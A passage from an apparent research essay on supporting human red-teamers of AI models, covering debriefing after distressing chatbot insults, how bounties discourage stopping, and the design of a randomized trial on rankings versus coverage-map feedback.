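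After the task, the researchers offered a five-minute guided breathing exercise, then interviewed and debriefed the participants. In the debriefing, they explained the purpose of the study, told participants that discomfort was a normal reaction and gave them information about free counselling. We don't know whether any of this helped, because the researchers measured distress only before the breathing exercise. No participant reported lasting distress, but the researchers did no long-term follow-up and had already screened out seven applicants who seemed at higher risk.

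Debriefing might correct misunderstandings as well as calm people down. Some participants took the chatbot's insults as evidence of what society secretly thinks of them. A debriefer could explain that the chatbot was responding to prompts designed to produce insults, so its replies don't show what the public thinks. Kim and colleagues also recommend teaching people about such replies beforehand. Other support makes it easier to stop. Everyone in the study would receive full pay even if they left early, and one person stopped ten minutes early. A bounty makes stopping harder, because someone who is upset but close to a success loses money by leaving.

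To test whether debriefing reduces red-teamers' distress more than rest does, researchers could randomly assign them to a debriefing or an equally long rest. They could measure distress before the task, after it, after the debriefing or rest, and a week later. Both groups should have access to counselling and be free to stop without losing pay.

### The missing trial

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned human red-teamers to different kinds of feedback. In one of the closest human studies, from *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 practitioners tested AI systems first without AI help, then with suggestions based on categories of risk, and then with suggestions based on imagined users. Because of this order, the study can't separate the effect of each tool from the effect of practice. The practitioners also received the suggestions as help during the task, rather than as feedback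 on what they had already tried.

A useful trial would give teams of five the same model, instructions, working time and flat pay. Every team would get a reviewer's verdict on each record. A random third of the teams would get nothing more, another third would also see a daily ranking by number of failures, and the rest would also see a daily coverage map. Bounties would need a separate trial to keep the effect of money separate from the effect of information.

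The main result should be the number of different kinds of failure each team finds, with serious ones also counted separately. Counting by team matters because if five people all find the same eight kinds, adding up their individual counts would give 40 instead of eight. By the rule of thumb for sample size, detecting a difference of one standard deviation would take about 16 teams in each condition, or 240 people in all, nearly twice as many as took part in OpenAI's exercise. Afterwards, every team should test a different model without rankings or maps, to see whether people keep searching broadly once the feedback stops.

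The reviewers who sort the failures shouldn't know which feedback each team received. They also shouldn't use the coverage map as their list of kinds of failure, because that would give the teams with the map an unfair advantage and might leave failures that aren't on it uncounted.
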